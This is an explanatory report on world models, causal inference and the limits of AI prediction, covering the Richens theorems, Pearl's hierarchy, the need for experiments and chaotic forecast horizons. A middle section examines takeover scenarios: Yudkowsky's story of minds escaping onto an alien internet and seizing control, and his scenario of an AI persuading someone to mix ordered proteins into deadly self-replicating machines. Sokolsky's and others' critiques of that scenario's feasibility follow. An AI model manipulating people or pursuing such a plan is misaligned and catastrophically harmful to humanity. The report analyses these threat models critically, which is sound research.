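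The result for hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows which state it is in. This is because the goals in the proof take no skill to carry out. With unlimited time, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as the goal requires. The only decision that matters is still the first one, which depends on knowing the odds.

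Cifuentes points out that such an agent may reach its goal without knowing it. If the goals are about what the agent can observe, the result no longer holds in general. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could be perfect at every such goal while knowing nothing about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be a good strategy. So the extension doesn't settle how much a robot with a camera must know about what it can't see.

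Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, a goal such as "boils at most 25 times in 50" covers an enormous number of possible sequences, and the agent has to weigh them all together. His version offers only two sequences at a time, such as a run of boils or a run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on three boils in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on a single failure than on four boils in a row. Then P³ is at least 1 − P and P⁴ is at most 1 − P, so P is between 0.68 and 0.72. These two choices reveal the kettle's reliability almost as precisely as the 50-press version did, though they wouldn't work as well for every value of P. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n as the goals get deeper.

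### Can the world serve as its own model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps looking at its surroundings and reacting to them doesn't need an internal copy. He thought all intelligent behaviour could arise this way.

The thermostat described earlier works this way, measuring the temperature instead of predicting it. Gershenson (2011), in *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy*, similarly recommends supplementing prediction with adaptation where prediction is limited, as living things constantly do. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have built agents that work across many tasks without explicit models.

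They reply to Brooks that an agent without an *explicit* model has still learned an implicit one if it reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Such an agent has to learn how the world behaves however it is trained, which removes one of the main reasons for leaving out an explicit model.

Observation can't replace this knowledge when an agent has to commit before there is anything to observe. The agents in the theorem may look at the state after every step, but by then they have already raised an arm. The maintenance robot is in the same position if it has time for only one attempt. If it could try the repair and still fetch the engineer after a failure, it could manage with a much poorer model. Brooks's approach works best where mistakes do little harm and the agent can correct them.

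The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks later remarked that critics often took his paper to advocate no representation at all. He was arguing against the traditional assumption that a machine needs an objective model with separate objects, tracked over time and matched one-to-one with things in the world. The theorem doesn't require such a model, because the probabilities could be spread through a policy in a form that no one would recognise as a list of objects.

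Richens and colleagues argue that an older, seemingly similar result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970), proves much less than its usual summary, which is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible follows a deterministic policy, and Conant and Ashby treat that policy as the model. A machine that takes the same action in every state could therefore count as a model, although no one could use it to predict anything.

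### Which parts of the model must be right

The original theorem uses a single failure rate for every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unrealistic. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and chooses actions based only on the goal and the present state, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some goal deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate.

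This proof is less damaging than it sounds, because it covers only agents without memory. Such an agent can't leave the hall by the left door, come back, and then leave by the right door, because it will take the same door both times. An agent that remembers what it has done can. Still, small shortfalls can compound for any agent. One that achieves 99% of the best possible chance at each of 100 independent stages achieves only 37% of the best possible chance overall. So it is also hard to keep the failure rate fixed at great depth, which is the condition under which the original theorem gives its most accurate models.

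Lu and colleagues therefore ask which individual transitions an agent must know. Buying something online, for example, may depend on logging in, choosing the right version of the product and submitting the order form. An agent that understands these steps can be completely wrong about the rest of the site and still make the purchase. They prove a separate bound for each transition, and each bound requires the agent to perform well only on goals designed to test that transition. In a small test world, they put their bound at 0.67 percentage points at a depth of 100, compared with 5.31 for the original. But part of their bound depends only on the failure rate and doesn't shrink with depth. With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound can't fall below 0.03, so the original is better for very deep goals.

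They also tested agents in a simulated maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This contrast is partly built in, because the agent planned with its own model and the test picks out transitions where the agent's behaviour fits the true probabilities. The test also needs those probabilities, or good estimates of them, as an input, so people can use it to check an agent in a world they already understand, but not to learn how an unfamiliar world works.

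This supports the middle version of the claim about superintelligence, which requires only a model that is complete enough. The maze agent reached the door even though its model was badly wrong elsewhere.

### What follows for the claim

The theorem measures an agent's success against the best achievable chance, which may be low. An agent that needs a six on one throw of a fair die has a failure rate of zero by this measure, even though it fails five times in six. The theorem requires an accurate model, but that model is only as detailed as its states, so it may leave out how the die is thrown.

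We also learn little from the theorem about a system that merely outperforms people, which is all the relative version requires. Suppose the best achievable chance of reaching some goal is 90%, humans manage 10%, and a machine manages 30%. The machine is three times as successful as humans, but its failure rate, measured against the best achievable chance, is two-thirds. If it did equally well at every goal of depth 11, the bound would allow an error of 0.39 in a probability of 0.5, so it could be far ahead of humans and still have hardly any model of the world.

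The assumption that the agent can always return to any state excludes everything irreversible. Death and extinction violate it, and so does the original tea example, because the agent can't restore spoiled leaves. The proof relies on counting how often something happens over many tries, which is impossible for an event that ends the tries. An agent might still need to know the risk of such an event to choose well between a dangerous route and a safe one, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might have had to develop world models because failing on the first attempt could kill them, but their theorem doesn't cover worlds where failure kills. The extensions by Cifuentes and by Lu and colleagues also assume that the agent can always return to any state.

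The theorem shows that broad competence requires an accurate model, but it doesn't show that any system can get one. Someone who doubts that a machine could ever learn such a model of the whole world can accept the proof and conclude that no machine will come close to the best achievable chance of success across all goals. Richens and colleagues treat the result as a limit on strong AI. They write that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. An agent that must also cope with changed conditions needs causal knowledge that the transition function may not contain. Where an agent can't learn a good enough model in advance, Richens and colleagues expect that it will have to keep learning while it acts, at a rate limited by how fast it can interact with the world.

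## What observation alone cannot show and experiments must supply

A computer could learn to predict every entry in a hospital's records and still be wrong about what would happen if the doctors prescribed differently. Changing a prescription is an intervention, which means setting a value rather than observing it. Similarly, a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm.

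Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of y in cases where x happens to hold, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when someone brings x about. A planner needs P(y | do(x)) because it has to predict the results of its own actions. It can estimate this probability by acting. If it only watches others act, it learns P(y | x), which can differ from P(y | do(x)) whenever the reasons for an action also affect the result.

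### Two hospitals with the same records

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) presents two systems that produce the same observations but respond differently to treatment. They are like two hospitals where half the patients get a drug. In both hospitals, half of the patients who get the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't.

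In the first hospital, the doctors flip a coin to decide whom to treat, and the drug does nothing.

In the second, there are four equally common types of patient. For reasons missing from the records, the doctors treat only two of them:

| Type of patient | Gets the drug | Recovers in the records | Would recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers anyway, responds to the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
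| Recovers anyway, doesn't respond | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs help, responds to the drug | No | No | Yes |
| Needs help, doesn't respond | Yes | No | No |

With 100 patients of each type, 100 of the 200 treated patients recover, and so do 100 of the 200 untreated ones. The records look exactly like those of the first hospital. But if the doctors treated everyone, 300 of the 400 would recover. The drug helps only patients of the third type, who never get it.

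A million more records would show the same proportions. If the doctors instead chose whom to treat by coin flip, about 75% of treated patients would recover, compared with 50% of the others. A trial with 60 patients in each group would probably reveal the difference.

Records can also make a drug look helpful when giving it to everyone would lower survival. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, but only 32% of those who didn't. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The drug saves patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in resistant patients. About 44% of patients survive under the doctors' usual practice. A planner that read the survival rates as effects of the drug and treated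 everyone would cut that to 25%.

The records can still give the right answer to someone who knows how the doctors decide. Suppose the doctors look only at blood pressure, but sometimes depart from their rule for unrelated reasons. An analyst can then compare patients within each blood-pressure group. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, but only 1.6% of the other treated patients do. About 24% of the population has high blood pressure, so if everyone were treated, 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 1.6%, or about 25%, would survive. This calculation assumes that the doctors look at nothing else that affects survival, which the records alone can't confirm. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations.

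### The causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers. The first, seeing, includes questions such as how likely recovery is among patients who took a drug. The second, doing, includes how likely a patient is to recover if we give them the drug. The third, imagining, includes whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

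In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at the next unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

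Experiments have a similar limit. If half the patients in a trial's treatment group survive and half in its control group do too, the drug may do nothing, or it may save a quarter of patients and kill another quarter. A planner can often manage without knowing which, since it mainly needs to know the results of its actions.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that no amount of computing time, memory or data from a lower layer closes the gap. This is a problem for the premise that a system could learn every interaction in the world, because a faster mind reading the same hospital records still could not tell which of the two possibilities is true.

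But they also warn that the theorem does not rule out causal conclusions. An observer who knows part of the causal structure can often work out the rest, as with the blood-pressure rule. People who already know the mechanism, as in Newtonian physics, can calculate the result of an action no one has tried. The theorem shows that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than passive data.

### Coping with changed conditions

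A ship's captain who stays in harbour whenever the barometer is low will usually do well without knowing why the rule works. But suppose someone tells him that a child has pushed the needle down. If he knows only that low readings and storms go together, he will stay in harbour without reason. He would ignore the reading if he knew that air pressure moves the needle and that moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

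*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent needs causal knowledge to handle a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings. The agent observes some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision, and gets a score that depends on both. Someone then intervenes on the surroundings, for example by fixing one variable or shifting its value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must choose well without any practice in the new conditions.

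The proof works like the bets about the kettle. An observer describes a mixture of changes, such as a 30% chance that someone has fixed the needle at "low", and asks the agent for its decision. The observer then varies the percentages until the decision changes, and works out the underlying probabilities from the points where it does. If the agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, the observer can, in almost all environments, recover the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects the score, including variables the agent can't see.

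An approximate causal model can still be reconstructed from an agent that falls slightly short of the best score. When the shortfall is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well after such changes.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She can't experiment on them to find out what has changed. To judge who is most at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that judges risk as well as she does must have learned the same relations.

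The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in their surroundings, and few real agents come close to this. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as a diagnosis, and not actions that do, such as boiling a kettle. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended, since they made this assumption mainly to simplify it. *General agents contain world models* suggests that the two results may belong to a hierarchy of agents, similar to Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which handling new tasks and handling changed surroundings require different degrees of causal knowledge.

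Together, the two theorems imply that a system that only observes needs a causal model to cope with changed conditions, but its observations don't determine one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that rewarding a system for robustness doesn't help if its training data fit several possible causal models equally well. A system that learns from text is somewhat better off than the hospital computer, because the text includes reports of experiments. It can learn about interventions it hasn't performed by reading about randomised trials, but reading can't give it the results of experiments no one has run.

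### The ideal learner

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is a mathematical answer to the question of how well an unlimited mind could learn from observation. The learner considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. After each observation, the learner raises the weights of the programs that predicted it well and lowers the others. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

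Suppose the observations arrive as a string of zeros and ones, and the shortest program that gives the true probabilities is K bits long. Then the learner's expected squared errors, added up over the whole infinite future, total at most

(K × ln 2) / 2.

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the learner's total expected squared error is at most 347. On average, its probability is therefore off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 observations, however long it watches. By comparison, one uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains about 7 million bits. So if a process is simple and computable, an ideal observer needs little data to predict it.

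No machine can carry out this procedure, because some programs run forever without producing another forecast and no general method can identify all of them in advance. A real learner can only approximate it, and the bound doesn't apply to the approximation.

The bound also covers only what the learner observes. Suppose the learner reads the second hospital's records and soon predicts the next entry as well as anyone could. A program describing the first hospital makes exactly the same predictions as one describing the second, so no record can change their relative weights. The first hospital is probably simpler to describe, since its drug does nothing, and if so the ideal learner would favour the wrong program forever. AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, learns in this way and also chooses actions, but it has no such guarantee about the results of actions it never takes.

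### How much could a fast mind get from little data?

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in code, one bit per second. After six weeks, people have about 4 million bits and work out that the message is a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and by the fourth they have worked out most of the physics of the world the pictures show. The senders turn out to be rather dim and to think vastly more slowly than humans. The humans eventually escape onto the aliens' internet and take control within three alien days.

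Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would stand in the same relation to us. He claims that such a mind, attached to a webcam, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data can reveal only so much, and the limit is that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But 20 well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility from a million, and he argues that human scientists come nowhere near this limit.

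A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the webcam records the wrong things. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times that force. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each apple would move about a nanometre. (The post gives a tenth of that, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

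The camera shows apples falling straight down, with no visible attraction between them. A constant downward pull explains this, and so does a room on an accelerating spaceship. To explain it by masses attracting each other, the observer has to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish, who first measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, used a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out the wind. The physicist argues that an AI with the same information people had could discover the laws of physics far faster, but not without the experiments. He adds that the apple and grass in his illustrations were computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

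Commenters defended the original claim. One argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when both are written as equations, even though it is much harder to calculate with. Since both theories predict nearly the same fall, the commenter said, an ideal reasoner would consider both. Another thought that a purely Newtonian world couldn't produce apples, so the apple is evidence of other physics. The physicist replied that his graphics also showed apples.

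Much of this disagreement is about how strong the claim is. Yudkowsky says only that the theory would be under consideration, and a mind that had explored enough mathematics might well list it after three frames. But a planner needs to know which candidate is right and the values of its constants, and three frames contain almost no information about those. *That Alien Message* itself says that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can work out the sex of the third from that statement.

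The story is persuasive about how much people overlook in evidence they already have, but weaker as an argument that experiments are unnecessary. Even its humans learn from the aliens' published physics experiments, and they need an alien to mix the vials for their first nanomachines.

### Trial and error

The same vials appear in Yudkowsky's best-known account of how an AI might kill everyone. The AI orders proteins from an online supplier and persuades someone to mix them, and the mixture forms a tiny factory that builds deadly self-replicating machines. Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) objects that the plan assumes every step works without a long series of failures.

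Sokolsky's evidence is historical. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after researchers first synthesised such vaccines. Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after the virus was sequenced, but it was building on those decades of work. Until an AI has capable robots, it also depends on people for physical work. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need people for at least 30 years.

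The figure of 30 years is the weakest part of the argument. The intervals don't measure how long the experiments took because, as a commenter pointed out, they include long periods when few people were working on the problem or the necessary materials didn't exist. An AI would also start with the physics and chemistry people have already discovered. Another commenter agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but doubted that it would have to be as slow as humans, especially if people were cooperating with it, though working in secret would slow it down.

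The two sides also disagree about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky says it solved a problem that people once thought even a superintelligence might not solve. Sokolsky answers that it predicted only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle proteins joined to each other or to other molecules. A 2024 version does predict such combinations, so that part of the objection no longer holds, but predicting a structure still falls short of designing a working factory.

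A commenter's best reply is that a designer can choose which problems to face. An AI could avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict and use many simple parts instead of a few complicated ones. Bridge engineers similarly choose standard beams over exotic shapes. This reduces the number of experiments, but someone still has to find out which parts are predictable and whether they work together. How well simulation can answer those questions depends partly on how much computation it requires, a topic covered later in this report.

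The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists further ways to save time in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. An AI might practise in simulation, find a faster test that is just as reliable, or build equipment that runs experiments more quickly. It might also test many things at once and separate the results afterwards, which is worthwhile if extra thinking is easier for it than waiting. It could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 independent tests is right about 98% of the time.

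That works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If all 101 use the same strain of mouse, and the drug affects that strain differently from humans, they can all be wrong together. Some processes also can't be split into parts that run at the same time. A commenter quoted by Sokolsky says a computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory. More factories would produce more chips, but the first chip of a new design would take just as long. Similarly, an automated laboratory can run day and night, but cells still grow at their own speed.

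### Skills that no one has recorded

Reed (2026) makes a related argument about skills in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks AI systems that can do AI research would have nothing to practise on inside a data centre, so he doubts the common expectation that they will quickly improve themselves into a general superintelligence there. For most work, he argues, the available text describes or discusses the task but doesn't record how anyone did it. Training on such text is like learning chess from commentary without any games. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work itself.

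Reed considers three replies. The first is that better algorithms will learn from fewer examples, but he answers that this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. The second is that the system could simulate what it needs. He answers that it couldn't tell whether it was improving at a task it didn't yet understand, and that some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until customers choose. The third is that the system could leave the data centre knowing little and learn very quickly on the job. He doubts that anyone could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

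His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A sealed-off AI might keep raising its test scores while getting no better at anything outside. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning a strategy that is useless five minutes into play.

Reed is right that launching a new product is an intervention no one has yet made, so old sales records may not settle how people will receive it. But "no data" is too strong for most skills. People learn much from manuals and case histories before their first day at work, and a system that had read all of them would start with an informed guess. His chess comparison also has a limit. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. This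 worked because the rules of chess are completely known and the computer can tell who won. His argument is strongest for tasks that lack both features. He claims only that superintelligence would have to come through long and expensive use in the real economy, not that it is impossible.

### Where trials are cheap and where they are slow

In mathematics, a proof-checking program can verify each step without experiments or observations of the world. The axioms already contain everything needed, so the difficulty is finding the proof. Software is nearly as easy to check. If a test takes one minute, a thousand computers can run 1.4 million tests in a day, and a failed test usually harms no one.

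Even in software, code that passes its tests may not be useful. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems taken from real projects. The graders check whether the code works, but maintainers also have to keep working with it. Automatic grading measures only part of what matters, and assessing the rest still takes human time.

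Clinical medicine is much slower. Moderna had its first batch of vaccine within weeks, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Much of that time was spent testing the vaccine in people. A quick measurement, such as a blood test, can sometimes stand in for the outcome that matters, but researchers first have to show that it predicts that outcome, which usually means waiting for the outcome at least once. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years, and enrolling more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner.

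Institutions are even harder to experiment on. A government can try a teaching method in some schools and compare them with others, but it has only one central bank and one constitution. A pension reform may take decades to show its full effect. By then much else has changed too, and there is no second copy of the country to serve as a control group. If the reform goes badly, the government can't return everyone to where they started.

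## How far ahead a model can predict

Even a model that has learned the right rules for some part of the world must measure the present state to make a forecast, and no measurement is exact. Often a small error at the start leads to only a small error later. In a chaotic system, though, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the popular example of a butterfly that flaps its wings in Argentina and a tornado that strikes Texas three weeks later. In an otherwise identical world without the butterfly, there is no tornado. Even if the rules fix every later state exactly, as Laplace thought they did, a slight error about the present can make a forecast useless.

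### The horizon formula

Let δ₀ be the error in measuring the present state, and let λ be the rate at which errors grow, so that after time t the error is about δ₀e^(λt). If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

When Δ is as large as the system's normal variation, T is the prediction horizon, after which the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages.

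The time over which a model can predict grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same time, about 2.3/λ. Reducing the error from a millimetre to a tenth of a millimetre extends the prediction as much as reducing it from a tenth to a hundredth, though the second improvement is usually much harder.

In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, according to a figure quoted in the forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. If the disks are five centimetres wide, a player who can judge the ball's position to a millimetre loses track of it after about two collisions. A machine that measured the ball's position to the width of an atom, ten million times more accurately, would lose track after about twelve.

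*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests the formula on an even simpler system. The rule is to square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. Starting from 0.5, this gives −1.65, then 0.82, then −1.22, and the values never settle into a repeating pattern. In the paper, the number is an object's position in metres, and the first measurement is off by one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. The forecast then holds for 49 steps before it is off by more than 50%.

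A measurement a million times more accurate extends the forecast by 25 steps, to 74, or about four steps for each tenfold improvement. This implies that λ is about 0.55 per step (ln 1,000,000 ÷ 25), so errors grow by about 74% at each step. According to the paper, the finest measurement possible in our universe would be accurate to the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. With that accuracy, the forecast would hold for only about 154 steps, 3.14 times as long as the original.

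The same paper includes a simulation of three bodies attracting each other by gravity. With a measurement error the width of an atom, the forecast lasts 1,865 seconds. With an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, it lasts 10,394 seconds. Making the measurement 10²⁵ times as fine makes the forecast last 5.6 times as long.

The paper uses these figures to argue that superintelligences would plan only modestly better than people. But the horizon also depends on λ, which varies enormously between systems. The inner solar system, for example, is also chaotic, yet errors in the planets' calculated positions take roughly five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, a 15-metre error in the Earth's position would take over 100 million years to become as large as the distance to the Sun, so this chaos doesn't matter for planning a trip to Mars.

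### When better measurement stops helping

The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain why this assumption fails in a turbulent fluid such as the atmosphere, where small eddies change much faster than large ones. An error in modeling a small eddy spreads to eddies twice its size in roughly the time the small eddy takes to turn over, then to eddies twice as large again. An eddy half the size of another turns over in about 63% of the time.

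Suppose the largest eddies take five days to turn over. A forecaster who can measure only those gets about five days of useful forecast. Measuring eddies half that size adds 3.1 days, a quarter that size adds 2.0, and an eighth adds 1.2. These additions shrink so quickly that the total never exceeds 13.5 days, however fine the measurements. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids have a forecast horizon of this kind, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

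At very small scales, viscosity smooths out the eddies and the original formula applies again, but errors there grow so fast that this doesn't help in practice. By Valadão and colleagues' figures for an ordinary wind, extending the forecast by one turnover of the largest eddies would require measurements finer by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. The random motion of molecules would swamp the measurements long before they became that fine.

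Valadão and colleagues conclude that a butterfly could change the weather in theory, but that its effect may shrink until no one could distinguish it from this thermal noise. They used a simplified model of turbulence to follow a disturbance too small for eddies to form at its scale. Viscosity shrank the disturbance by several orders of magnitude before it started to grow.

Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence could not be all-knowing because no one can remove all uncertainty. Better instruments, better theories, more exact arithmetic and a fuller account of outside forces can reduce some of it, but thermal noise and quantum effects remain. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects things people can see. Beyond that point, no forecaster can make reliable predictions, however intelligent.

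This argument is persuasive for pinball, but less conclusive for systems where nobody has shown that errors grow all the way up from atoms. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that such growth is difficult to prove for most systems people care about, including the human brain, where a non-chaotic level in between might stop it.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied case. The idea of a two-week limit goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. By the formula, measurements ten times more accurate would add more than 16 days to a forecast at that rate. The estimated gain was much smaller in later, more detailed models. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15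 days in total. Other researchers simulated pairs of nearly identical atmospheres and found that the two stopped resembling each other after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, recount this history and then challenge the limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses its prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. Their method has four steps:

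1. Run GraphCast from the best available estimate of the weather at the start.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that followed.
3. Calculate how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, and adjust them all slightly.
4. Repeat this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. At ten days, the squared error fell by 86% on average and by 77% in the least successful case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts met the usual standard for practical skill until day 27.5 and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

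The method can't forecast next month's weather, because it requires that weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim claim only that some starting states give skilful forecasts of the real atmosphere after four weeks. They argue that no such states should exist if small errors really wiped out all trace of the starting state within two weeks.

But a starting state chosen in hindsight can produce a good fit even when nothing is predictable. For example, one chaotic rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If each number is recorded as heads when it is at least one half and tails otherwise, then for any record of 30 coin tosses, some starting number, specified to about one part in a billion, reproduces the whole record. That starting number doesn't help predict toss 31. The starting states in the GraphCast experiment contained only about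 1.6% as many numbers as the weather they had to match, but this is weak protection against the same problem, because the coin rule matches 30 tosses with the decimal places of a single number.

Vonich and Hakim also tried their adjusted starting states in another learned model, Pangu-Weather. After four days, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. This gap suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than bringing the starting state closer to the truth, though some of the gap has other causes, such as Pangu-Weather using only part of the adjusted data.

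A follow-up by the same researchers, Vonich and Hakim (2026), makes this more likely. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state, so you can't tell from a good fit which of the two was wrong. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if they improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The error reduction fell to 31% for GraphCast and was 21% for Pangu-Weather. They now say that overfitting, or fitting one particular record in a way that doesn't carry over to new cases, makes it less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit.

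### Why a less detailed model can forecast better

Learned weather models also lack some of the chaos that is supposed to limit how far ahead weather can be predicted. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the models' training data, which leave out small, fast events such as individual gusts. One such model, Pangu-Weather, has versions that predict different numbers of hours ahead. When applied repeatedly, the 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the one-hour version did so for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors also grew rapidly in the one-hour version, more like they do in physics-based simulations.

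The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to build up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times as accurately as a network trained on everything, even though the second network behaved more like the real system. The first network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them, so errors about them couldn't spread.

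*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four learned models that forecast probabilities. The models forecast skilfully but reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors poorly, so simulations with them can't settle how predictable the real atmosphere is. Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with real weather, so this objection doesn't refute their findings. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, but this remains an open question.

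These results complicate the idea that a superintelligence should want the most complete model it can get. More detail could only help a model that had no mistakes and perfect measurements, but with imperfect models and measurements, leaving things out can improve forecasts. This partly explains why learned weather models now rival the best physics-based ones after training on about 40 years of records, far fewer than the 10³⁰ years once estimated to be necessary.

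### What remains predictable

Without hindsight, single forecasts still fail early. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), learned models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than long-run averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson give the same figure for physics-based simulations. A forecaster can forecast further ahead by predicting less detail, for example by giving probabilities for a week's average temperature instead of the temperature on a particular day. Some of the daily errors cancel in the average, and slow influences such as the ocean continue to affect the temperature.

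Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, forecast the weather for days 19–25 and 26–32 using programs that correct existing forecasts by learning from past mistakes. They divided the past weather at each place into five equally common ranges and gave a probability for each. For temperature in 2024, the corrected forecasts scored just under 0.2, on a scale where 0 is no better than using the historical frequencies and 1 is perfect.

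Rain is harder to predict. In autumn 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts held a competition in which teams submitted their forecasts before the weather happened. Guan and colleagues came first in every category, ahead of 34 other teams' systems, but scored only 0.06 to 0.07 for rain. The standard models of all six official forecasting centres in the comparison scored below zero. So forecasts beyond two weeks have a little skill. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) reports that a learned model equalled the European Centre's physics-based forecasts of weekly averages by weeks five and six, and did better on temperature.

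Over still longer periods, only the statistics may be predictable. In the rule from *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, nobody can predict the number after 200 steps, but it will certainly be between −2 and 2. A more exact starting measurement hardly improves the prediction of that range, so a superintelligence with better instruments would have little advantage over anyone else. Statistics are often all a planner needs. A bridge engineer has to know how strong the wind is likely to get in a century, but not which day the strongest wind will come.

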